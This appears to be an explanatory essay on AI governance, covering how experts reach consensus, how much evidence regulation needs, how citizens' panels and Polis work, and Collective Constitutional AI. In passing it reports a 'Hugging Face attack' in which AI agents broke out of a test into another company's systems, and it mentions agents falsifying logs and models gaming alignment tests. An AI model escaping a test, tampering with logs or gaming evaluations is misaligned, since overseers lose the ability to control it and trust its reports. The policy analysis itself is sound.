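METR wants more than OpenAI has agreed to. In July, according to The Decoder, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks. In October it described how an assessment could establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Evaluators would ideally have the same access as an employee studying the same questions, including to the code that trains the models. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be "less expansive" than the one METR described.

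*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a good argument for publishing as much as possible. Speaking for herself, Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant can audit a company because there are agreed rules for what counts as profit. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to game it. An auditor's certificate would therefore mean little more than that some competent people looked and weren't too worried. If the evidence is public, other researchers can dispute it, and standards may develop from those disputes.

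This conflicts with the redactions that companies want. A law could compromise by listing what a company must always publish, such as the number and type of incidents and the tests it ran, and letting it show the rest only to evaluators with clearance. After the Hugging Face investigation, it would make sense for that list to include the scope of any outside inquiry and who set that scope.

### How experts reach a consensus

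Experts who accept the same facts can still read them differently. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but agrees that such tools can do terrible damage. A legislator might turn to one of the panels that try to work out what experts agree on, since picking the person with the most impressive title won't settle the disagreement.

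The best-known expert assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it. He and his team recruited the writers, while governments and international organizations nominated an advisory panel that could comment on drafts but not dictate the text. About 100 experts guided the second edition, from early 2026, and 30 countries and organizations backed it. That edition says that some experts think losing control of AI could plausibly lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. That sentence is honest, but readers can't tell from it how many experts are on each side or what evidence would change their minds.

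Climate scientists express uncertainty more exactly. In reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, and the scientists can separately state how confident they are in a finding. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown it later but also gives each of them a chance to weaken it. It would be difficult to give an honest probability for loss of control today, but a panel could at least give one for narrower claims, such as that current monitoring would catch an agent that falsifies its logs.

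The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly wants the panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. They serve as individuals, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. These rules keep one country or company from dominating the panel, but they don't ensure that it includes people who disagree about the risks.

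The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, began as a draft list of research priorities. The organizers of a conference in Singapore circulated the draft and revised it with the help of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The list covers building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them once they are in use. Rivals can agree on such a list because much of this research would benefit all of them. A document like this mostly leaves out disagreements, so it can help a legislator decide what research to fund but not whether to limit a training run.

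In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani argues that there are ways to produce evidence about AI and some new ways to summarize it, but still no mechanism for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to run pilots based on the IPCC's experience. He rejects two likely objections, that researchers disagree too much and that policy isn't the conference's business. The conference would at least bring in skeptics whom a safety panel might not invite. But many of its leading researchers work for the companies that the policies would regulate, and few of its participants know much about how agencies enforce rules.

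### Who counts as an expert?

People who know how to build AI may not know the arguments about its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence," the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and not being switched off. He also found that 58% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight," the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts' views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

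The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. That could help, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and people who find the arguments silly stop reading. The survey can't separate these explanations. It was small, the experts chose whether to take part, and someone can understand an idea without knowing its name.

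According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, 272 experts surveyed by MIT thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad cyberattack might cause losses that large while killing far fewer people. A legislator who hears that "experts" put a risk at 10% should ask what they were predicting and what they are experts in. A machine-learning professor who has never studied loss of control can still be the right witness on whether a company's benchmark measures what the company says it does.

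### How much evidence should come first?

If experts can't agree on the risks, lawmakers could wait until they know more. Bommasani and a group of well-known computer scientists seemed to lean that way in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which called for policy based on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. They wanted more research on marginal risk, more transparency from companies, and better early warning.

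Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They worry that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, especially when the industry controls much of the evidence, though they don't object to evidence itself. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also asked for more research before regulation, and benefited from the delay. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for this, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and find that the EU, China, the US and four other countries all have much left to do.

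The two sides were fairly close. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and his co-authors also said that policy should generate evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who test their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, similarly recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It counted modeling and prediction as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Bommasani helped write the report, and Fei-Fei Li, who had also signed the 2024 proposal, helped lead it.

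The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence the expensive rules need. Learned Hand's test for negligence, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, shows why one standard of proof can't fit every rule. Suppose the harm is $10 billion. A reporting rule that costs $50 million and lets officials prevent the harm pays for itself if the probability of harm is above 0.5%. Halting training at a cost of $5 billion would need a probability above 50%. Few people can defend a precise estimate of such a probability, but it is much easier to be confident that it exceeds 0.5% than that it exceeds 50%. The calculation also assumes that the rule works, which is often the weakest assumption.

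The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents would break out of a test and into another company's systems, which people could still treat as speculative in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. It also supports what Casper and his co-authors say about who holds the evidence, since Congress was still asking OpenAI in September for a count of earlier incidents.

### Is the debate too technical?

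Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher in system safety, criticizes AI safety experts for treating safety as a property of a model that engineers can measure and repair. He makes this argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report. System safety researchers, who have studied accidents with software for decades, treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people, procedures and institutions. A classic case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware that would have blocked the overdoses, and it dismissed early complaints from hospitals. Testing the software alone would have missed much of this. Dobbe thinks policymakers should design rules around organizations and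 the way people use AI from the start, rather than adding these considerations after the technical measures.

Much of the Hugging Face story supports him. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident didn't know about it. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. So the company had a suitable technical safeguard but had not applied it to the tests where its models were most dangerous.

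The answer to Dobbe is that organizations also need technical knowledge to know what to look for. With a better reporting procedure, OpenAI's leaders would have learned about the message board, but someone still had to understand why notes in a package store were alarming. The model was also unreleased, so rules about how customers use AI would not have applied to it. Dobbe acknowledges that the international report recognizes the need for system safety, and a regulator can ask both technical and organizational questions. In practice, the organizational ones are easier to leave out. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them, and several of the questions Casar couldn't get answered were about who had decided what, when, and whom they had told.

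## What can the public contribute, and how do citizens' panels on AI work?

An evaluator can measure how often a company's monitoring misses an AI agent that tampers with its own logs, but her tests can't show how many misses are acceptable, because that depends on how much risk people will tolerate. Legislators can guess at the answer, commission a poll, or ask a group of ordinary people to spend several days on it. In a citizens' panel, also called a citizens' assembly, organizers choose such a group by lot, help its members learn about the issue and ask them for recommendations.

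### Why ask people who don't build AI?

One argument for involving the public is legitimacy. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, write that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities should include everyone, not just a privileged few. Some advocates also expect participation to restore trust in government. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it adopted new digital tools and ways of communicating with citizens. But a lot else changed in Taiwan in those years, including the party in power.

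A 2024 Belgian panel was less encouraging. Its members gained trust in citizens' panels, but their trust in the federal government rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 out of 5, and their trust in EU institutions fell from 3.5 to 3.4. The legitimacy argument is stronger as a claim about what people are owed than as a prediction that they will trust the government more.

Members of the public also know things about daily life that drafters may miss. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI that can record what the wearer sees. Most disliked the idea of glasses that decide when to record, but some pointed out that a person with poor sight might want the glasses to read text aloud all day without asking permission each time (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). A law that required consent before every capture would make the glasses much less useful to that person. Disability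 organizations would probably have raised this too, and faster, so the case for consulting the public is strongest where no organization speaks for the people affected.

The best argument for asking the public is that experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Critics reply that frontier AI is too complicated for people who have only a few days to learn about it. Members of the UK's People's Panel on AI argued that citizens serve on juries, so they are "already trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions" (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The comparison is only partly right, because a jury decides a narrow question after hearing witnesses called by each side, while a panel on AI usually gets a broad question and hears speakers chosen by its organizers.

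Rose would have the public set values and priorities and experts handle the technical side. This is sensible, but it assumes that people know what they want before they see the technical options. The policymakers in Bucknall's example about counting compute didn't, and citizens will have the same difficulty. Organizers therefore have to explain some of the technical detail by presenting citizens with options and the consequences of each.

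Another objection is that elected legislators already represent the public, and that voters can remove them but can't remove 60 people chosen by lottery. This is a good reason for a panel to advise and a legislature to decide. It's a weaker reason to do without panels, because a voter chooses a candidate based on taxes, health care and many other issues, so nobody can tell from her vote what she thinks about deepfakes.

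Panels are also expensive. The Belgian organizers offered each member €320 for three weekends, or about €19,000 for all 60, which may have been a small part of the total. They also paid for 16,200 letters, facilitators, interpreters, meals, childcare, and hotels for people who lived far away. Spending that much on a minor question, such as the layout of a reporting form, would not make sense. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, combined polls, surveys and an open call for evidence with deliberative research for its commission on AI in healthcare, according to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. With a mix like this, organizers can reserve the slow method, deliberation, for the questions that need it.

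### What polls can and can't tell a legislator

Polls are much cheaper and reach far more people. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that they agree on little about how to do it or whom to trust with it. One survey he cites found that Americans trust independent experts over the federal government and industry to set guardrails. A legislator can infer from these figures, and from the 86% of voters who want companies to keep a shutdown capability, that a bill on frontier models probably won't lose her votes and that she might want an independent body in it.

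Polls don't tell a legislator what a bill should say. If a pollster asked whether "shut down" should include copies of a model that people have already downloaded, most respondents would probably say yes, although no developer can shut down those copies. The pollster would learn only that people like being able to switch off dangerous machines.

The discussion about AI glasses shows how much people's answers depend on the statement they are given. Stanford's researchers asked participants, before and after they discussed the question, who should decide how people use the glasses in public.

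| Statement about AI glasses in public | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| People should decide for themselves, based on social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Governments should decide | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| Companies should decide | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| The AI assistant on the glasses should decide | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| There should be no rules | 35.8% | 24.3% |

By the end, 64.5% of participants opposed having no rules, and 67.9% wanted people to decide for themselves. A campaigner for regulation could quote the first figure, and a manufacturer could quote the second. The shares add up to more than 132%, so at least 32% held both views. Some of them may count social norms as a kind of rule, which would make the two views consistent. But these figures give an official very little help in deciding whether to write a regulation.

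Even the rise in support for government is doubtful. Support grew by 7.3 percentage points while the share with no opinion fell by 7.4, and opposition hardly changed. The average score went from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.377).

### Framing the question and finding volunteers

Whoever commissions a panel usually writes the question, and broad questions tend to get broad answers. The Belgian government asked how citizens viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities they saw, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will sell agents, though a participant could still ask for tight limits.

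A narrower approach is to start from a real law. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people about proposals in Colorado's AI act, including the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use decision-making software (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

Next, the organizers look for volunteers. The Belgians sent letters to 16,200 addresses chosen at random within groups. Half went to people in less favorable socioeconomic circumstances, who are less inclined to join panels, and the organizers also invited extra young people. They received 1,170 acceptances, or 7.2%. Recruiting door to door can reach people who throw official letters away. Recruiters for an EU panel in 2026 did this in 150 randomly selected places across all the member states, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026).

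In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer (2026) looks at three American cases and finds that Americans are ready and willing to take part in well-designed deliberation. That may be true of many people once someone has persuaded them to come. But more than nine in ten of the Belgian letters produced no volunteer, and the people who say yes differ from the rest, so organizers don't rely on simple random selection.

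### How the draw works

Suppose organizers invite 20,000 adults at random and 4% accept, giving them 800 volunteers for 100 seats. Suppose also that 35% of adults have a degree, but that graduates are keener to take part and make up 480 of the volunteers. A simple lottery would give graduates about 60 of the 100 seats, so the organizers set quotas of 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else.

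| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats | Chance for each volunteer | Chance for each person invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 7,000 | 480 | 35 | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| No degree | 13,000 | 320 | 65 | 20.3% | 0.5% |

A volunteer without a degree is now almost three times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with one. Everyone who was sent an invitation still had the same chance, on average, of ending up on the panel, with or without a degree, because the quotas offset graduates' greater readiness to say yes. The selection looks unfair if you compare only the volunteers.

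Real quotas cover several characteristics at once, which makes the draw harder. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. The panel might also need 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without. Software looks for combinations of volunteers that satisfy every quota and picks one at random, while keeping each volunteer's odds as fair as the quotas allow. Its designers also try to remove reasons to lie, such as the one in the example above, where a graduate could nearly triple her chances by not mentioning her degree.

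Quotas correct only for characteristics that the organizers record. The 320 volunteers without degrees are about 2.5% of the non-graduates invited, and they may be unusually interested in AI or unusually willing to attend meetings. The Belgian draw took account of language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in European elections, but not attitudes toward AI. At the start of the panel, members gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that AI has many useful applications. Nearly all Belgians may think so, or skeptics may have been less likely to take part. A quota for attitudes toward AI would have helped to rule out the second explanation.

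### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos and colleagues looked at records from three American and 22 Canadian assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at unusually high rates. Organizers often set quotas for these same groups, so dropouts can leave a panel less representative than the one originally drawn.

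Organizers choose alternates for panel members who drop out in advance, because the opening day is too late to find anyone. Some draw a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others give extra seats to groups whose members they expect to drop out.

Suppose a panel has 25 members under 30, each with a 20% chance of dropping out, and 75 older members, each with a 4% chance. On average it will lose five young members and three older ones. If the organizers pick eight alternates in the same proportions as the panel, they get two young people and six older ones, and about 90% of the time they will not have enough young replacements. If they instead pick five young alternates and three older ones, still eight in total, they will run short of young replacements only about 38% of the time.

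Assos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It estimates each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, and then looks for the set of alternates A that makes the following sum as small as possible:

expected shortfall = Σ P(D) × (the smallest shortfall that alternates from A can leave if the members in D drop out)

D stands for any group of members who might drop out together, and the sum runs over all such groups. A panel of 100 has 2^100 such groups, or about 10^30, which is too many to check, so the algorithm simulates the opening day many times, in effect flipping a weighted coin for each member, and picks the alternates who do best on average. It also looks at combinations of characteristics, since a 22-year-old without a degree can fill two gaps at once. On data from real assemblies, it kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

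The algorithm that chooses alternates can count any missed quota as a complete failure, or it can measure how far the panel is from meeting its quotas. Measuring the distance is safer because nobody knows dropout rates exactly. Small errors in the estimated rates can lead to a very bad choice of alternates under the all-or-nothing definition, but the damage grows only in proportion to the error when the algorithm measures distance.

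Practical help may matter just as much. The Belgian organizers called everyone they had drawn, arranged childcare and let people bring a companion. All 60 members attended the first weekend, and only three left later.

### Learning, discussing and voting

On their first day, the Belgian members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields such as health, defense and job placement, and wrote down questions that experts answered the next morning. On the second weekend, they split into small groups to discuss topics they had chosen, and rotated between them. Facilitators ran the discussions, and members could speak their own language throughout. On the third weekend, a new set of experts criticized the draft, and the members revised it and voted on each message.

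Almost all the votes were close to unanimous, but the report that Belgium's EU Council presidency published, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), also includes the objections. One member opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, partly because it is hard to work out whether the polluter is the user or the developer, a question that anyone drafting such a rule would have to answer.

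In a Deliberative Poll, the method that Stanford's lab uses, participants fill in a questionnaire, read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then fill in the questionnaire again. They don't write a joint text. In the poll about the glasses, participants met by video on a platform that managed the speaking order, prompted quiet people to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. A control group filled in the questionnaire both times without attending, which helps researchers separate the effect of the event from that of the news.

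When participants don't have to write a joint text, they are under less pressure to agree, and the result shows how many of them disagree. But they can only rate proposals that somebody else has written, whereas the Belgian participants could put their own ideas into the final report.

### Who chooses the experts?

The choice of speakers is the weakest point of every panel. Most members arrive knowing little about the subject and learn much of it from speakers the organizers have chosen. If the selection is one-sided, members can reach a sincere and well-argued conclusion without knowing what they missed.

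The risk is greatest when a company organizes the event. Meta, which sells AI glasses, held the discussion about them with Stanford. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and the participants' own small groups wrote the questions for the experts. These safeguards are real, but the committee also supplied many of the experts, and someone who has approved a briefing is less likely to tell the participants that it leaves out the main problem. The discussion of AI agents, which Meta held with Microsoft and four other companies, had a similar arrangement. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some of them then served as experts, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

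More than half of the participants in the glasses discussion also used a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing. This restriction presumably keeps the chatbot from giving invented or off-topic answers. It also means a person who suspects the briefing left something out can't use the chatbot to find it.

Stanford researchers found that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was higher after deliberation in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025.

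| Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

People may like AI more after these events because they understand it better, or because events run with an AI company tend to present AI in a good light. A control group can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the event changed people's minds, and a biased event would do that too. An organizer could test them by running two groups on the same question and letting critics of the industry choose the experts for one of them.

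A government can also have an interest in a panel's result. Belgium's presidency of the EU Council was counting on AI to help digitize European industry. During the panel, members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is odd because they predicted in their report that AI would change the jobs of around 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs.

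As a precaution, the Belgian organizers began with what members already thought about AI instead of an expert's overview, so that no presentation would frame the discussion. A committee of specialists in AI, deliberation and government also oversaw the process, met four times and could watch the sessions, but it was supposed to promote the panel too. Nothing suggests that anyone slanted the evidence, but with 60 people and no control group, nobody can say how much of the change came from good arguments and how much from 15 impressive demonstrations.

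Courts guard against one-sided evidence by letting each side call witnesses. On an AI panel, a developer and one of its critics could each name some of the speakers, and the panel members could ask for others. A technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr, cited by the Living Library, describes who commissions company-led deliberations, for what purpose and with what remit. Readers should check these details before trusting the percentages from such deliberations.

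### What panels on AI have said

The panels differ so much in size and purpose that their results are hard to compare.

| Panel | Members | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | AI and the UK's AI Safety Summit | 7 recommendations |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots | Surveys before and after |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | How AI should develop in the EU | 9 key messages |
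| Meta forum, 2024 | About 900 in five countries | AI agents | Surveys before and after |
| US and Colorado deliberation, 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI act | Surveys before and after |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | AI agents | Surveys before and after |
| Meta forum, 2025 | 319 in the US | AI glasses | Surveys before and after |
| EU panel, 2026 | About 150 | Democratic resilience, including AI | 23 recommendations |

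The figure for the 2023 forum comes from Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, and the 2024 figure comes from CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

The British panel met for a week in November 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members went to public events, questioned experts and followed the news from the summit. They asked for a global governing body for AI, a British system that gives citizens a central role in decisions, and training for workers, perhaps paid for by employers. They were glad the summit had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, but wanted to hear more about the harm social media is already doing, who holds power over the technology, and practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The panel took a wider view of the risks than most American state committees did.

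The Belgian panel members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and wanted a person involved throughout important decisions, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan, not only at the end. They were ambitious for European companies and worried about monopolies. They admitted that they had not fully developed a vision for taxation and the wider economy, and proposed a separate panel on it. Some members thought they didn't know enough to include the subject at all. Their ability to recognize the limits of what they had learned partly answers the objection that AI is too complicated for the public.

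In the 2025 discussion of AI agents, American and Indian participants favored using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before finalizing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred one that asks about their cultural norms to one that infers them from location or language.

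People who discussed AI glasses changed their minds most where the choice was concrete. Opposition to glasses that record whenever the AI decides to rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and support for recording only when the wearer says so rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. In private settings, 83.5% wanted people to decide for themselves, but 80.4% thought that workplaces and schools should make their own rules, up from 62.7% before the discussion.

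The Colorado deliberation came closest to the work of a legislature, since its participants considered provisions of an actual law. They discussed consumer rights and AI in the workplace, health care and housing. Stanford's researchers compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. With a sample of only 52, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way if half the participants support a provision, so only a large majority would show what Coloradans want. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

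The latest large panel dealt with AI only in passing. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries discussed democratic resilience, or how well a democracy withstands pressures such as disinformation. They met in Brussels in September 2026, online in October, and in Brussels again from November 20 to 22. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times lists AI among the topics they discussed, along with safe social media, media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises.

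Newer local efforts include the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, both of which Rose mentions. But the subjects in the table are mostly about how people use AI, or how it is used on them. They don't include how capable a frontier model may become before it needs permission, or who may order a company to switch it off. Legislators most lack guidance about acceptable risk on those two questions.

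### How precise were the recommendations?

Many of the panels' recommendations were too vague to act on. The British panel's sixth recommendation calls for "inclusive collaboration, to set out a vision of life" in which AI enhances and balances human needs. A minister could easily agree to this, but officials would not know how to carry it out. The EU panel's work on technology is similarly vague, at least as summarised in Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. The panel calls for reliable information and safe online spaces, and for people to benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed.

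The same British panel also made a much better suggestion, a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that would protect companies' intellectual property but that they could share openly when something goes wrong. The panel named something to build and when to use it, though a drafter would still have to decide what the recorder stores, who may open it and what counts as going wrong. Less than three years later, members of Congress were asking OpenAI for its logs without getting them.

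Some of the Belgian ideas were precise too. Members suggested a minimum age for certain AI applications, with access only through official apps such as Itsme, which Belgians use to prove their identity online. They were also surprised that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk. A lawyer would know where to make that change, but it might not do what the members wanted, because the Act's high-risk duties are mainly for companies that build or use systems for purposes such as hiring. Those duties would do little to stop an anonymous troll with a downloaded model. The same request also covered "fake news", which is a kind of content rather than a kind of AI system.

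The organizers had made such mistakes more likely. They deliberately left out how AI works, because they considered citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological," and they asked for a vision instead of recommendations so that the result wouldn't quickly become obsolete. Sixty people can agree on a vision more easily than on detailed recommendations, just as a legislature can more easily pass a requirement of "reasonable care" than a list of specific precautions.

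A panel could give more precise advice without its members needing to be engineers. Organizers could give them two or three drafts of the same rule, such as one that requires a suspect model to be shut down within an hour and one that first allows a day to move hospitals and other critical users to a backup. Experts would explain the drawbacks of each draft and what it would miss. The members could then choose one, change it, or ask the experts to write another.

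## Can public input be gathered at scale and used to shape AI systems?

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI had only 60 members. Online tools can reach far more people, and software can do some of the facilitators' work. Developers have used such tools to help decide how their models should behave, and they can act on the answers by retraining a model, without waiting for a legislature.

### How Polis measures agreement

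Polis is an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups, best known for its use in Taiwan. An organizer asks a question and usually supplies a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also write short statements of their own for others to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a person who dislikes one has to vote against it or write a better one.

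The Polis software records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements, and fills the gaps in everyone else's record with the average vote on each statement. It then draws a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups without using their age, party or income.

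Each statement gets a score for agreement across the groups, which multiplies together one fraction per group:

score = Π (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted yet, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis. Here is the score for two statements with the same total support:

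| | Group A | Group B | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 80 of 100 agree | 40 of 100 agree | 120 of 200 | 81/102 × 41/102 = 0.32 |
| Second statement | 60 of 100 agree | 60 of 100 agree | 120 of 200 | 61/102 × 61/102 = 0.36 |

An ordinary poll would rank these statements equally, but Polis scores the one with even support across groups higher. The difference grows when nearly everyone in one group opposes a statement. If all of Group A and only five people in Group B agree, the statement has a majority of 105 to 95 but scores 0.06.

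The score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. A statement that 70% of every group supports scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which arises when groups differ in size. Suppose one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters. The first has the support of 60% of each group and scores 0.36 (ignoring the extra 1 and 2). The second has the support of everyone in the small group but only 30 people in the large one, and scores 0.43. Polis would rank the second statement higher, although most of the large group doesn't support it.

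Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of a single one. Their method takes every other statement in turn, splits the participants into those who approved of it and those who didn't, and checks how much support the statement being scored has on both sides. The score is the average over all these splits. This can pick up divisions that a single map misses, such as one between people who otherwise vote alike. Their measures were also more robust than Polis's when many votes were missing, which matters because most participants vote on only a fraction of the statements.

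Participants may also see some of the results while still voting, so Polis can influence the opinions it measures. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges this in *Criticisms of the Methodology*, along with the question of whether Polis is meant to survey people or bring them to a consensus.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a written principle, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. The list of principles is the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the thousands of choices by paid raters that other training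 methods use.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, although the organizers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

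The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that a constitution couldn't meet. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity," for example, because the model had no way to report anything. An AI agent with an email account can report things, so the same statement would now raise a serious question that the public should hear about.

The researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring statements because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement to pass. The researchers chose 95 only to keep the two constitutions about equally long, so that the training would be likely to work and the results would be comparable.

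The researchers merged statements that said the same thing and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Vote totals had no effect after that, so a principle that had barely passed the cutoff counted as much in training as the most popular one. Finally, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

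About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The models themselves were similar in ability:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
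| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
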